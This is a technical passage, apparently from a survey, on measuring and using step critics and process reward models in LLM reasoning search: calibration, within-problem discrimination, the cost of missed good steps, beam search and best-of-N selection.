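All three signals were calibrated separately for each model and task, then compared on the same 842 questions. The models answered 28% of these questions correctly, which gives an outcome variance of 0.202.

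| Signal | ECE | Calibration error | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.033 | 0.002 | 0.032 | 0.171 |
| Internal probe | 0.034 | 0.002 | 0.052 | 0.152 |
| Sampling agreement | 0.068 | 0.008 | 0.064 | 0.147 |

Stated confidence has the lowest ECE but the worst Brier score, because it has half the resolution of sampling agreement. It stays calibrated by remaining close to the base rate. In nine of the ten combinations of model and task, it never exceeded 0.50, so a threshold slightly above 0.50 would have rejected every correct answer there. Sampling agreement separates right answers from wrong ones better, but it takes about ten times as much compute.

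The same threshold also distorted a comparison between the signals. With a threshold of 0.5, Ghosh and colleagues counted 86 questions with low stated confidence and high confidence from the other signals, but only 9 with the reverse. They attribute most of this imbalance to the threshold, since stated confidence almost never rose above it. When they subtracted sampling agreement from stated confidence for each question, the average difference was only −0.006, which suggests that the models don't systematically understate their confidence.

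These signals are about whole answers, but the three critics that Agnihotri and Kapoor rescaled, which score reasoning steps, also had different Brier scores despite nearly equal ECEs.

### Pooled figures and choices within a problem

A critic can do well on precision, recall, ECE and resolution and still be useless for choosing between candidates. Suppose a policy writes ten candidate steps for an easy problem, nine of them good, and ten for a hard problem, one of them good. The critic gives every candidate for the easy problem a score of 0.9 and every candidate for the hard one a score of 0.1, which are the two problems' success rates.

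With a threshold of 0.5, the search accepts all ten candidates for the easy problem and none for the hard one. Nine of the ten accepted steps are good, and there are ten good steps in total, so precision and recall are both 0.9. The ECE is zero. The area under the ROC curve over all 20 candidates is 0.90, and resolution is 0.16, four times that of critic A.

Within each problem, though, all ten candidates have the same score, so the critic can't rank them. A search that picks the best-scoring candidate must choose at random, and a search that prunes by threshold drops the hard problem's only good step. All of the critic's resolution comes from distinguishing the easy problem from the hard one. This could help allocate computation between problems, but not choose which candidate to continue.

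Averaging recall over problems reveals the fault. Recall is 1 on the easy problem and 0 on the hard one, so the average is 0.5. The pooled recall of 0.9 gives the easy problem nine times as much weight because that problem has nine times as many good candidates.

Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs*, use a similar example to argue for measuring discrimination within each question. Their measure takes every pair made up of one correct and one incorrect answer to the same question and calculates the share of pairs in which the correct answer has the higher confidence. Two details matter when applying it to steps:

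- Under their formula, a tie counts as a failure, so a critic with constant scores gets 0. Counting ties as half gives such a critic 0.5, the usual value for chance.
- Pooling the pairs gives most weight to problems of medium difficulty. With 30 candidates, a problem with 15 good ones contributes 225 pairs, while a problem with one good one contributes only 29. If hard problems matter most, it is better to calculate the share for each problem and then average.

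Problems whose candidates are all good or all bad contribute no pairs, so a developer should also report how many problems the measure covers.

Taubenfeld and colleagues tested four ways of getting a confidence score from a language model. They sampled 30 answers per question and averaged the results over nine models and four sets of reasoning questions. They used each score to weight the sampled answers in a majority vote. The last column below compares a weighted vote over ten samples with an ordinary majority vote of the same accuracy, and shows how many fewer samples the weighted vote needed.

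| Confidence score | ECE after temperature scaling | Correct answer scored higher | Samples saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model writes 0 or 1 | 0.005 | 52.2% | 10% |
| Model writes a number from 0 to 100 | 0.046 | 56.1% | 30% |
| Probability of the written response | 0.090 | 59.0% | 31% |
| Probability of writing "1" when choosing between 0 and 1 | 0.030 | 62.3% | 46% |

The best-calibrated score is the worst at distinguishing right from wrong answers to the same question, and it saves the fewest samples. But calibration and discrimination aren't simply opposed, since the score with the second-lowest expected calibration error is the most useful. Both scores are based on the model's choice between 0 and 1. The more useful one is the probability of "1", whereas the best-calibrated one is only the digit the model writes, which leaves many candidates tied.

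Four methods are too few to establish a general relationship, and the experiment concerned finished answers, though the distinction applies to step critics too.

Pooling may also inflate agreement between confidence signals. Across all questions, Ghosh and colleagues found a correlation of 0.09 between raw stated confidence and the internal probe. After they calibrated each signal separately for each combination of model and task, the pooled correlation rose to 0.83. They attribute most of this to differences in difficulty, because calibration moves both signals towards each combination's success rate. Differences in difficulty may also explain some of the resolution in their results.

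Developers can often reuse the data from a calibration test to test a critic within problems. Park and colleagues, for example, sample several independent solutions to each question and estimate the success probability of every prefix. With such data, a developer can compare prefixes of the same length from the same question and check, without additional rollouts, whether the critic gives higher scores to those with more successful rollouts. Candidates that branch from the same prefix would match beam search more closely, but the developer would have to sample them separately.

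### Discrimination on hard problems

A critic can become much worse at separating good from bad when the easy problems are removed. *Give Up to Get More* (Bae, 2026) measured how well existing reward models separated correct from incorrect finished answers by Llama-3.1-8B on MATH500, a set of competition mathematics problems, and GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. The table gives the area under the ROC curve (chance is 0.50) for all problems and for hard ones, which Llama-3.1-8B solved less than 20% of the time.

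| Reward model | MATH500, all | MATH500, hard | GPQA, all | GPQA, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen PRM | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.44 |
| Eurus PRM | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| GRM | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.52 |
| InternLM2 | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.51 |

For the two PRMs, an answer's score is its lowest step score, so the figures don't measure how well the PRMs judge individual steps. Only the Qwen PRM was clearly informative about hard mathematics problems, and none of the nine reward models that Bae screened did better than 0.52 on hard GPQA questions.

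The drop has two likely causes. Hard problems may be harder to judge, and restricting the test to them removes much of the contrast between easy and hard problems. That contrast raises a pooled ROC area even if the critic can't rank answers within a problem. In the example with 20 candidates, the area would fall from 0.90 to 0.50 if the test contained only the hard problem, although the critic's scores would be the same. We can't separate the two causes using Bae's figures. Even the figures for hard problems pool answers to different questions, so they don't measure discrimination within a problem.

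Recall fell too. For each test, Bae set the threshold so that the critic accepted a chosen share of wrong answers. Here the hard problems are those the policy solved less than 30% of the time.

| Questions | Target share of wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted by the Qwen PRM, all | Right answers accepted by the Qwen PRM, hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 1% | 36.8% | 15% |
| MATH500 | 5% | 71.7% | 54% |
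| GPQA | 1% | 6.2% | 2% |
| GPQA | 5% | 12.3% | 3% |

The policy's average success rate was 13% on the hard MATH500 problems and 12% on the hard GPQA questions. If we use these as base rates and set the Qwen PRM to accept 5% of wrong answers, its precision is about 0.62 on the MATH500 problems but only 0.08 on the GPQA questions. The GPQA answers it accepts are therefore less likely to be right than answers picked at random.

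### AlphaLLM's value function and PRM

In 2024, Tian and colleagues tested two step critics that differed in much the same way as critics A and B. They built both for AlphaLLM, which combines tree search with Llama-2, a family of open models now several generations old. The precision, recall and ECE in the table are their results on the GSM8K test set. The remaining figures are calculated from precision and recall. The false positive rate also depends on the base rate, which they don't report, so it is calculated for three assumed base rates.

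| | Value function | PRM |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.82 | 0.62 |
| Recall | 0.79 | 0.90 |
| ECE | 0.032 | 0.375 |
| F1 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| False positive rate, base rate 0.3 | 0.07 | 0.24 |
| False positive rate, base rate 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.55 |
| False positive rate, base rate 0.6 | 0.26 | 0.83 |
| Highest possible base rate | 0.85 | 0.64 |

The last row follows because a critic can't accept more bad steps than there are. With a recall of 0.90 and a precision of 0.62, the PRM would have to accept more than that if the base rate of good steps were above about 0.64. If both critics scored the same steps, this limit also applies to the value function.

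The value function was well calibrated, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of only 0.032, but it rejected 21% of the good steps. If half of all the steps were good, about a fifth of the steps it rejected were good.

The 13-billion-parameter value function learned by minimising squared error against final rewards. This error is lowest when the function outputs the average reward, which here is the probability of success, so we would expect it to be well calibrated.

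The PRM started as a copy of the 70-billion-parameter policy. It was prompted to judge whether the last step was correct by writing "True" or "False", but its labels came from the value function's training data. A step was labelled good if its value was above an unstated threshold.

Such labels may explain the PRM's poor calibration, though Tian and colleagues didn't test this. Suppose a program estimates each prefix's value from 20 rollouts and labels it "True" if more than half succeed. A prefix with a success probability of 0.6 then gets the label "True" about 76% of the time, and one with a probability of 0.4 gets it about 13% of the time. A PRM that learned these frequencies perfectly would score the two prefixes at 0.76 and 0.13, which are too extreme as estimates of success. A lower labelling threshold would make "True" more common and could produce a critic with high recall and low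 precision, like this PRM.

This explanation works only if the values were averages over several rollouts. If each value came from a single attempt, it was either 0 or 1, so any threshold between them would leave the labels unchanged, and the probability of "True" could still match the success rate. Tian and colleagues' description fits either case.

Another possible cause is the way they turned the PRM's output into a score. If "True" counted as 1 and "False" as 0, the ECE would equal the share of steps that the PRM misjudged. Given the PRM's precision and recall, that share would be 0.375 at a base rate of about 0.58, which is plausible because the policy solved 57.8% of GSM8K problems when it wrote one answer to each. The match with the reported ECE may be a coincidence, but if not, the reported ECE doesn't measure the PRM's probabilities. Keeping the probability of "True" might have produced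 a much more useful score, as in Taubenfeld and colleagues' experiment.

The PRM's higher recall doesn't prove that it was better at recognising good steps, because the value function could also have reached a recall of 0.90 with a lower threshold. Even accepting a random selection of about half the steps it rejected would have been enough. This would have given a precision of 0.60 at a base rate of 0.5, slightly below the PRM's 0.62, and 0.66 at a base rate of 0.58, which is better than the PRM. The two methods would have equal precision at a base rate of about 0.53. Since a lower threshold should do better than random selection, the PRM's advantage in recall may be due entirely to the choice of thresholds.

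F1 is also hard to interpret without the base rate. At a base rate of 0.5, a critic that accepts every step would get an F1 of 0.67, so the PRM's 0.73 is clearly better. But at a base rate of 0.58, accepting every step would also give 0.73.

Tian and colleagues nonetheless argue that the two critics complement each other, and they added the PRM's score to the value function's in their search. Accuracy on GSM8K rose from 84.9% to 85.9%. Adding a third critic, which scored finished attempts, raised it to 86.5%. The search ranked prefixes by the sum of the scores, so each critic's precision and recall at its own threshold didn't directly determine which steps the search explored.

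Giving the scores equal weights doesn't give the critics equal influence. If the PRM always scored a prefix 1 for "True" or 0 for "False", a prefix with a value of 0.3 and a PRM score of 1 would total 1.3, while a prefix with a value of 0.8 and a PRM score of 0 would total only 0.8. The PRM would then decide nearly every comparison on which the two critics disagreed, even though the value function was more precise and better calibrated.

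The gain of one percentage point is about 13 of the test set's 1,319 problems. Tian and colleagues don't report error bars, citing the computation required. If the searches with and without the PRM had different results on 100 problems, chance alone would produce a difference in the number solved with a standard deviation of about 10. The gain is therefore weak evidence that the PRM helped.

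## What missed good steps and accepted bad steps cost a search

When a search prunes by threshold, a path to the right answer has to pass the critic at every step. If the critic checks the path m times and accepts a good step with probability R each time, independently of the other checks, the path survives with probability Rᵐ.

| Recall | 5 checks | 10 checks | 30 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.79 | 0.31 | 0.09 | 0.001 |
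| 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.04 |
| 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.74 |

With a critic whose recall is 0.90, a search that depends on a single ten-step path would lose that path about two times in three.

Uneven recall across steps makes a correct path even less likely to survive. If recall is 0.98 on nine steps and 0.18 on the tenth, the average is still 0.90, but the path survives only 15% of the time. A critic that does badly at one depth can therefore make a search fail even if its average recall is good.

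A critic's errors along one path are often correlated, though, which makes a correct path more likely to survive. In the extreme case, the critic either accepts all ten steps of a solution or rejects them all, so a recall of 0.79 gives a survival rate of 0.79, instead of the 0.09 expected if errors were independent. Developers can measure the survival rate directly, as ProcessBench does, by finding the share of correct solutions that pass at every step.

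### The extra work below a bad step

Accepting a bad step doesn't remove any correct path. A search that can return to earlier prefixes loses only the time it spends below that step, but this can be a lot.

Suppose the policy writes four continuations of every accepted prefix, and every continuation of a bad prefix is also bad. With a false positive rate of F, each accepted bad prefix leads to 4F more on average. Take two critics with the rates calculated earlier for AlphaLLM's value function and PRM at a base rate of 0.5:

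- The *strict critic* has R = 0.79 and F = 0.17. Each accepted bad prefix leads to 0.68 more, so the branch dies out after about three accepted prefixes in total.
- The *lenient critic* has R = 0.90 and F = 0.55. Each accepted bad prefix leads to 2.2 more, so the tenth level below the original error contains over 2,600 accepted prefixes on average.

The lenient critic is almost four times as likely to keep a ten-step path (0.35 against 0.09), but the search may run out of time before it reaches the end.

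### Experiments on satisfiability and graph colouring

*Can Transformers Learn to Verify During Backtracking Search?* proves several results about both kinds of error in a search that would eventually try every branch if the critic never stopped it. A state is good if at least one complete solution lies below it. The paper counts turning back as positive. The results below count good states as positive instead, so the paper's "false-prune rate" is one minus recall.

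- A solution path survives with probability equal to the product of the critic's recall at each check, where each recall is conditional on the path having survived so far. If recall is always R, this is Rᵐ.
- If the critic never rejects a good state and the search has unlimited time, every solution stays within reach. The number of extra backtracks is at most the total size of the dead branches that the critic wrongly let the search enter.
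- To keep a path alive with probability q, the critic can reject at most a fraction 1 − q^(1/m) of good states, which is roughly ln(1/q)/m. For an even chance of survival, this is 6.7% with 10 checks, 3.4% with 20 and 1.7% with 40.

The main experiment used satisfiability problems, which require setting 50 true-or-false variables so that about 200 short conditions all hold. Each problem had at least one solution. The team replaced the learned critic with an exact solver and flipped some of its verdicts at random. The table's last column gives the prediction for a single path with 20 checks, the number the paper uses for these problems.

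| Recall | Problems solved | Predicted survival of one path |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 100% | 79% |
| 0.95 | 96% | 36% |
| 0.90 | 89% | 12% |
| 0.80 | 56% | 1% |
| 0.70 | 17% | 0.1% |
| 0.59 | 3.5% | under 0.1% |

When the team flipped verdicts on dead ends instead, the search still solved every problem, even with a false positive rate of 0.52.

The search does much better than the one-path prediction because most problems offer several routes to a solution. With k independent routes, the chance that at least one survives is 1 − (1 − Rᵐ)ᵏ. This formula fits the results closely, but m and k are fitted values, not counts from the search tree. With m fixed at 20, matching the result at a recall of 0.90 would take about 17 routes, and matching the result at 0.80 would take about 64.

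The same decline appeared with 100 variables, where fewer rejected good states were enough to cause it. It also appeared in graph colouring, where the task was to colour 30 points with four colours so that no two linked points had the same colour.

The false positive rate seems harmless in this experiment partly because the errors were independent, so a dead end that passes one check can still be caught one level down. A critic that repeats the same mistake at every level would let the search go much deeper into dead ends.

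Another experiment in the paper shows that a search that accepts dead ends solves fewer problems when time is limited. At each branch, a conventional solver tried to prove that the state was a dead end, and stopped if it reached a fixed number of conflicts. Such a check never rejects a good state, but it misses dead ends that are hard to prove. Without the check, the search solved 31.1% of problems and ran out of time on 53.3%. With up to 50 conflicts per check, it solved 79.1% and ran out of time on the other 20.9%.

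Learned dead-end detectors did worse. Too many of the states they rejected were good, even with more than ten times as much training data. The training data contained mostly easy dead ends near the surface, while the search met hard ones close to critical decisions.

The paper's small transformer, whose score for each state determines whether the search turns back, shows how much the threshold matters. On 682 graph-colouring states, its scores separated states with a visible contradiction from the rest almost perfectly, with an area under the ROC curve of 1.00. With a threshold of 0.5, it rejected no good states but accepted about 97% of the contradictory ones, and its ECE was about 0.34. A higher threshold would have rejected nearly all the contradictory states with almost no loss of recall.

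In these problems, a program can check a finished colouring or variable assignment exactly, so the search never submits a wrong answer from a bad branch. Most reasoning by language models has no such check. In a mathematics problem without one, a bad path can end in a wrong answer that looks like any other, so accepting bad steps lowers accuracy as well as wasting time.

### Several good prefixes at once

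A search is less likely to lose the solution if it has several good prefixes at each step, because the critic would have to reject all of them. If the critic has recall R and its errors are independent, the chance that at least one of g good prefixes passes is 1 − (1 − R)ᵍ. The table gives the chance that this happens at all ten steps.

| Good prefixes at each step | R = 0.79 | R = 0.90 |
|---|---|---|
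| 1 | 9% | 35% |
| 2 | 64% | 90% |
| 3 | 91% | 99% |
| 4 | 98% | 99.9% |

These figures assume that the survivors branch back into g good prefixes before each check. Four separate attempts that never branch do much worse. With R = 0.79, the chance that at least one survives all ten checks is 1 − (1 − 0.79¹⁰)⁴, or about 33%. Much of a beam's protection therefore comes from replacing lost prefixes with new continuations of the survivors.

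Correlated errors weaken this protection. Prefixes in a beam often share their first few steps and use the same method, so a critic that misjudges one is likely to misjudge the others. Suppose that at one step in ten, on average, the critic rejects every good prefix together, and otherwise rejects each one independently with probability 0.12. Its recall is still 0.79, but a search with four good prefixes at every step now has only a 35% chance of keeping a good one through ten steps. Adding more good prefixes can't raise that above 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, which is the chance of avoiding a shared rejection at all ten steps.

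Correlation along a path therefore tends to make Rᵐ underestimate that path's chance of surviving, while correlation across a beam makes the table above overestimate the chance for a group of similar paths.

### Keeping the highest-scoring prefixes

A beam search without a threshold keeps a good prefix with a low score if the competing prefixes score even lower. But the more bad prefixes there are among them, the more likely it is that at least one has a mistakenly high score.

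Suppose the scores contain normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ, and one good candidate has a true score 2σ above every bad one. If there is only one bad candidate, the good one ranks first 92% of the time.

| Bad rivals | Good candidate ranks first |
|---|---|
| 1 | 92% |
| 3 | 82% |
| 7 | 71% |
| 15 | 59% |
| 63 | 38% |

The area under the ROC curve is 0.92 in every row because it measures only how often a good candidate outscores a single bad one, not how often it outscores several bad ones at once.

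A search is much more likely to retain a good prefix if it keeps more of them. With one good candidate and seven bad ones, the critic ranks the good one in the top four 97% of the time. If every step has this mix, a search that keeps four prefixes has about a 70% chance of still having a good one after ten steps, compared with 3% for a search that keeps one.

Joo and Klabjan (2026), in *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide*, derive general bounds on this kind of failure. They assume that a critic's score is the true value plus a bounded bias and normally distributed noise that is independent across candidates. They also assume that neither the bias bound nor the noise level grows with depth, because later steps give clearer evidence about the result.

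A prefix is viable if it can still lead to the right answer. Suppose a search that keeps only the top prefix has N₊ viable candidates and N₋ non-viable ones, and let Γ be the largest advantage, in true value plus bias, that any viable candidate has over any non-viable one. Their first theorem states that, for any cutoff λ, the search picks a non-viable prefix with probability at least

Φ(λ/σ)^N₊ × [1 − Φ((Γ + λ)/σ)^N₋],

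where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. The left factor is the chance that the noise on every viable candidate stays below λ. The bracket is the chance that the noise on at least one non-viable candidate exceeds Γ + λ, which is enough to beat them all.

In the example with one good candidate and seven bad ones, Γ = 2σ, and the best choice of λ is about −0.7σ. The factors are then 0.24 and 0.51, so the theorem shows that the search fails at least 12% of the time. The true failure rate is 29%, more than twice this lower bound.

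Two extensions cover a whole search. One averages over the candidates the policy might generate, including the case where none is viable, and shows that the risks at successive steps multiply. The other applies to a beam of width w, where the bound includes a failure only if at least w non-viable candidates exceed the cutoff.

Writing more candidates can still help, because some of the extra ones may be good. If each candidate in the noise example is good with probability 0.2, the chance that the top-scoring one is good rises from 0.20 with one candidate to 0.70 with eight. The risk from extra candidates is greatest when the policy is weak and nearly all of them are bad.

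The noise model has other limits:

- Critics tend to make similar errors on similar prefixes. Joo and Klabjan state that the independent-noise assumption isn't meant to cover such errors, and they treat them separately.
- They count a prefix as viable if any continuation at all reaches the right answer, which is true of almost any prefix. To apply the theorems, a developer would have to choose a minimum success probability.

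Their remedy targets shared errors. Instead of keeping the m prefixes with the highest total score, their "maximin" search maximises

total score − B × √(sum of similarities over all pairs in the set),

where the sum counts each pair in both orders and includes each prefix paired with itself. Similarity is 1 for identical prefixes and close to 0 for unrelated ones. The penalty equals the largest total error that the critic could make on the set if its errors vary smoothly between similar prefixes, with B limiting their size.

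For example, suppose a search has to keep two of three prefixes, with scores of 0.90, 0.88 and 0.80. The top two are near copies and the third is unrelated. With B = 0.5, the pair of near copies scores 1.78 − 0.5 × √4 = 0.78, while the first and third together score 1.70 − 0.5 × √2 = 0.99. The search keeps the first and third, so an error shared by the near copies can't take both places in the beam.

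Joo and Klabjan tested this with two small policies and a 1.5-billion-parameter PRM from Skywork, on four sets of math problems with budgets of 16 and 64 attempts. The table shows accuracy on MATH-500.

| Policy and budget | Best-of-N | Ordinary PRM beam search | Maximin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, 16 | 75.2% | 72.4% | 76.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, 64 | 76.8% | 76.6% | 78.8% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, 16 | 63.4% | 63.2% | 63.8% |
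| Phi-3.5-mini, 64 | 65.8% | 66.4% | 70.2% |

Averaged over all 16 combinations of policy, problem set and budget, ordinary beam search was 0.6 percentage points less accurate than best-of-N, and maximin was 1.4 points more accurate. Joo and Klabjan report that maximin had the best or joint best result in 14 of the combinations and added only 0.27% to the running time with a budget of 16.

The paper reports an average relative improvement of 17–35% over ordinary beam search. This figure depends heavily on the two AIME competition sets, which have only 30 problems each. On one of them, accuracy rose from 8.9% to 16.7%, which is an 88% relative improvement but little more than two extra problems solved. Averaging the relative gains from the paper's table of accuracies gives between 3% and 28%, depending on the policy and budget. The average gain is about 2.1 percentage points.

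They also added random noise to the PRM's scores on 100 MATH-500 problems. Noise with a standard deviation of 1 reduced accuracy, relative to the noise-free result, by 12.7% for ordinary beam search and 1.4% for maximin. With a standard deviation of 3, the reductions were 16.9% and 5.4%. If the PRM's scores lie between 0 and 1, noise of that size makes the ranking almost random, yet ordinary beam search kept most of its accuracy, so the scores may have contributed little even without noise. The exact percentages are doubtful because the paper gives the noise-free accuracy of ordinary beam search as 76% in one sentence and 71% in another.

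### Tree search compared with best-of-N

A search that uses step scores has more chances than best-of-N both to save and to lose a good attempt. *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi, 2025) compares the two methods on 23 sets of math problems, with Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct as the policy and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, released by Zhang and colleagues, as the critic.

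| Method | Mean accuracy | Significantly worse than the best method? |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-8, using the last step's score | 72.7% | – |
| Beam search, 4 prefixes kept | 71.9% | No |
| Greedy search, 6 candidates per step | 71.6% | Yes |
| Greedy search, 20 candidates per step | 71.2% | Yes |
| Greedy search, adaptive number of candidates | 71.4% | Yes |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 71.2% | No |
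| Best-first search | 46.0% | Yes |

Greedy search keeps only the highest-scoring next step. The adaptive version keeps sampling next steps until the expected improvement in the best score no longer justifies sampling another. The significance tests compare methods on each set separately, so Monte Carlo tree search can have a lower mean than greedy search without being significantly worse than best-of-8.

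Best-first search continues the highest-scoring prefix anywhere in the tree and stops when it reaches a final answer. It therefore compares prefixes of different lengths, which is risky if the critic's scores depend on depth. It also finished far fewer attempts than the other methods.

Beam search and Monte Carlo tree search roughly matched best-of-8 but generated considerably more text. At least one of the eight attempts was correct for 79.8% of problems, so the policy often produced a correct answer that the critic didn't rank first.

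The pattern fits the argument about rivals. Greedy search depends on the critic's top choice at every step, and raising the number of candidates from 6 to 20 didn't improve its results. A beam of four can keep a good prefix that ranks third. The version of Monte Carlo tree search in this experiment used only the scores of finished attempts, so inaccurate scores for intermediate steps couldn't affect it.

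Cinquin and colleagues attribute the results to unreliable scores early in an attempt. The correlation between a prefix's score and whether the final answer was correct was about 0.5 near the end of an attempt but 0.37 ten steps earlier. The correlation was also lower on problem sets unlike the critic's training data.

Some of the decline with distance would occur even with a perfect critic. If a prefix has a success probability of 0.5, no score can predict whether a particular continuation will succeed. The critic was also trained to judge correctness rather than the chance of success. The experiment is good evidence that this critic is a poor guide for choosing steps, but it tested only one policy with one critic.

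### Submitting an accepted answer

A critic can also choose among finished answers. Suppose the policy writes N answers, each correct with probability p. The critic accepts correct answers with probability R and wrong ones with probability F, and the program submits one accepted answer at random. If the critic accepts none of them, the program submits nothing and fails.

The chance that a given answer is both right and accepted is a = Rp. The chance that it is accepted at all is s = Rp + F(1 − p). At least one of N independent answers is accepted with probability 1 − (1 − s)ᴺ, and a randomly chosen accepted answer is right with probability a/s. The success rate is therefore

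(a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)ᴺ).

As N grows, the second factor approaches 1 and the success rate approaches a/s, which is the critic's precision at a base rate of p. When N is small enough that Ns is well below 1, the second factor is about Ns, so the success rate is about Na = NRp. This approximation doesn't include the false positive rate, so recall matters most.

Here are the strict and lenient critics again, applied to whole answers with p = 0.2.

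| Answers sampled | Strict critic (R = 0.79, F = 0.17) | Lenient critic (R = 0.90, F = 0.55) | Perfect critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.36 |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.59 |
| 8 | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.83 |
| Limit | 0.54 | 0.29 | 1 |

The lenient critic has the higher success rate only with a single sample, and even then, submitting the answer without a critic would succeed 20% of the time. If the program submits a random answer whenever the critic rejects everything, both critics have a success rate of 0.20 at N = 1, and at N = 2 the strict critic has 0.30 and the lenient critic 0.26. So the advantage of high recall at small N depends on whether the program may abstain and whether abstaining counts as a failure.

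Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues (2025), in *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport*, analyse a program that keeps sampling until the critic accepts an answer. It needs 1/s samples on average, which is 3.4 with the strict critic and 1.6 with the lenient one. Their result for this method, when nothing limits how far the selected answers may depart from the policy's usual ones, is equivalent to a success rate of

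p + p(1 − p)(R − F)/s.

The second term is the gain over having no critic. At a given acceptance rate s, this gain is proportional to R − F, known as Youden's index, so a critic with R = F adds nothing. The index is 0.62 for the strict critic and 0.35 for the lenient one.

Iyengar (2026) derives the same success formula in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* and extends it to answers from several policies, assuming that candidates for a given problem are independent. Because problems differ in difficulty, the formula has to be applied to each problem and the results averaged. If p is 0.4 on half of the problems and zero on the others, the average p is still 0.2, but the strict critic's limit is 0.38 instead of 0.54.

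Variation in problem difficulty can matter a great deal for real policies. In Iyengar's data, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a model from 2024, solved MATH problems 27% of the time on average. If every problem were equally hard, ten attempts would include a right answer for 96% of them. The actual share was 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems. With many more attempts, the share of problems with at least one right answer rose to 98%, but majority voting's accuracy remained near 43%.

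The false positive rate may also change with the policy. Iyengar confirmed on three programming benchmarks that tests accept a larger share of wrong programs when more capable models write them. A precision limit calculated from a weak policy's mistakes may therefore be too high for a stronger policy.

#### Choosing the top-scoring answer

Iyengar proves that if the program submits the highest-scoring answer instead of a random accepted one, its success rate approaches the precision among the very highest scores, rather than the average precision, as N grows. Suppose p = 0.2 and the critic's scores are distributed as follows.

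| Score | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1% | 2% |
| 0.9 | 90% | 10% |
| Lower | 9% | 88% |

The success rate is 0.20 with one sample. With eight, it rises to 0.56, because the best score is usually 0.9 and most answers with that score are right. With 100, a score of 1.0 has probably appeared, and the success rate falls to 0.21. It approaches 0.11 as the number of samples grows. This critic separates right answers from wrong ones well overall, but a few wrong answers with extreme scores make a large search fail most of the time. The normal noise in the earlier example doesn't have this effect, because very high scores there come almost entirely from good candidates.

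#### Asking the critic again

Calling a critic several times on the same answer and taking a majority vote reduces errors only if the errors vary between calls. Iyengar shows that, when N is large, extra calls lower the limit if and only if they raise F by a larger factor than they raise R.

For example, suppose a language model judge accepts any right answer with probability 0.9 per call. For 30% of wrong answers the probability is 0.8, and for the rest it is 0. One call gives R = 0.9 and F = 0.24. A majority vote over many calls raises R to 1 and F to 0.30, because the judge now accepts that 30% of wrong answers every time. If p = 0.2, the limit falls from 0.48 to 0.45.

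Using different judges can have the same problem. In Iyengar's data, a third of the wrong MATH-500 answers were accepted by at least six of eight judges. Adding judges lowered the precision limit on MATH-500 but not on the GPQA science questions.

#### Planning from a small labelled sample

Iyengar uses the formula in a planning method called SPLIT. A developer collects a labelled pilot sample, typically 8 to 64 answers per problem, and estimates how difficulty and the critic's errors vary. SPLIT then predicts the success rate of each possible plan within a fixed budget. A plan sets which policies to use, how many answers to sample from each, and how many times to call the critic or what threshold to apply.

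The tests used published results from 26 models and 175 software-engineering agents on seven benchmarks. On problems outside the pilot, SPLIT's choices came within 0.02 to 0.8 percentage points of the best plan in hindsight. Every fixed rule in the comparison, such as always using the strongest model, lost at least 2.5 points in some setting.

SPLIT can choose a good plan even when its predictions are inaccurate, because an error that affects all plans equally doesn't change their order. The formula predicted the success rate clearly better than a fitted power-law curve with simulated critics and for software-engineering agents, and by a smaller margin for programs checked with real tests. It was no better than the curve at predicting the success of top-score selection or how often at least one answer is right.

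## Using scores as probabilities to decide how much to compute

A search can rank candidates correctly even when the critic's scores are badly calibrated. If a critic scores three prefixes at 0.99, 0.98 and 0.97 when their success probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the best prefix still comes first. Changing the scores without changing their order doesn't affect the ranking, as long as the program ranks by single scores and not by products or sums of scores.

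Four other decisions depend on the size of the score:

- *How many samples to draw.* A prefix that usually leads to a correct answer needs few samples, and one that rarely does needs many.
- *When to stop or give up.* If a correct answer is worth 1 and a sample costs 0.05, another sample is worth buying only while the success probability is above 0.05. A score of 0.3 on a prefix whose success probability is 0.03 makes the search keep paying.
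- *How to weigh the score against another number*, such as an exploration bonus or a second critic's score.
- *Which problem to work on next.* A score of 0.4 has to mean the same thing on an easy problem as on a hard one.

In Monte Carlo tree search, the third decision needs more than a ranking because the search adds an exploration bonus to each child's value and visits the child with the highest total. Suppose a prefix has had 25 visits, 20 to child A and 5 to child B, and the exploration constant is 0.5. The bonuses are 0.28 for A and 0.57 for B. With values of 0.6 and 0.5, the totals are 0.88 and 1.07, so the search visits B. If another critic ranks the children in the same order but scores them 0.8 and 0.4, the totals are 1.08 and 0.97, so the search visits A. A developer can tune the constant for a particular critic, but has to retune it if the spread of scores changes.

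### The number of samples

Suppose a policy draws n independent samples from a prefix with success probability p. All of them fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For this to be at least C, (1 − p)ⁿ can be at most 1 − C. Taking logarithms, and reversing the inequality because log(1 − p) is negative, gives

n ≥ log(1 − C) / log(1 − p).

For C = 0.99 and p = 0.3 this is 12.9, so the policy needs 13 samples. The table shows the effect of using a critic's score instead of the true value of 0.3.

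| Score | Samples ordered | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 44 | over 99.9% |
| 0.3 | 13 | 99% |
| 0.5 | 7 | 92% |
| 0.7 | 4 | 76% |
| 0.9 | 2 | 51% |
| 0.99 | 1 | 30% |

An underestimate wastes samples, while an overestimate loses answers.

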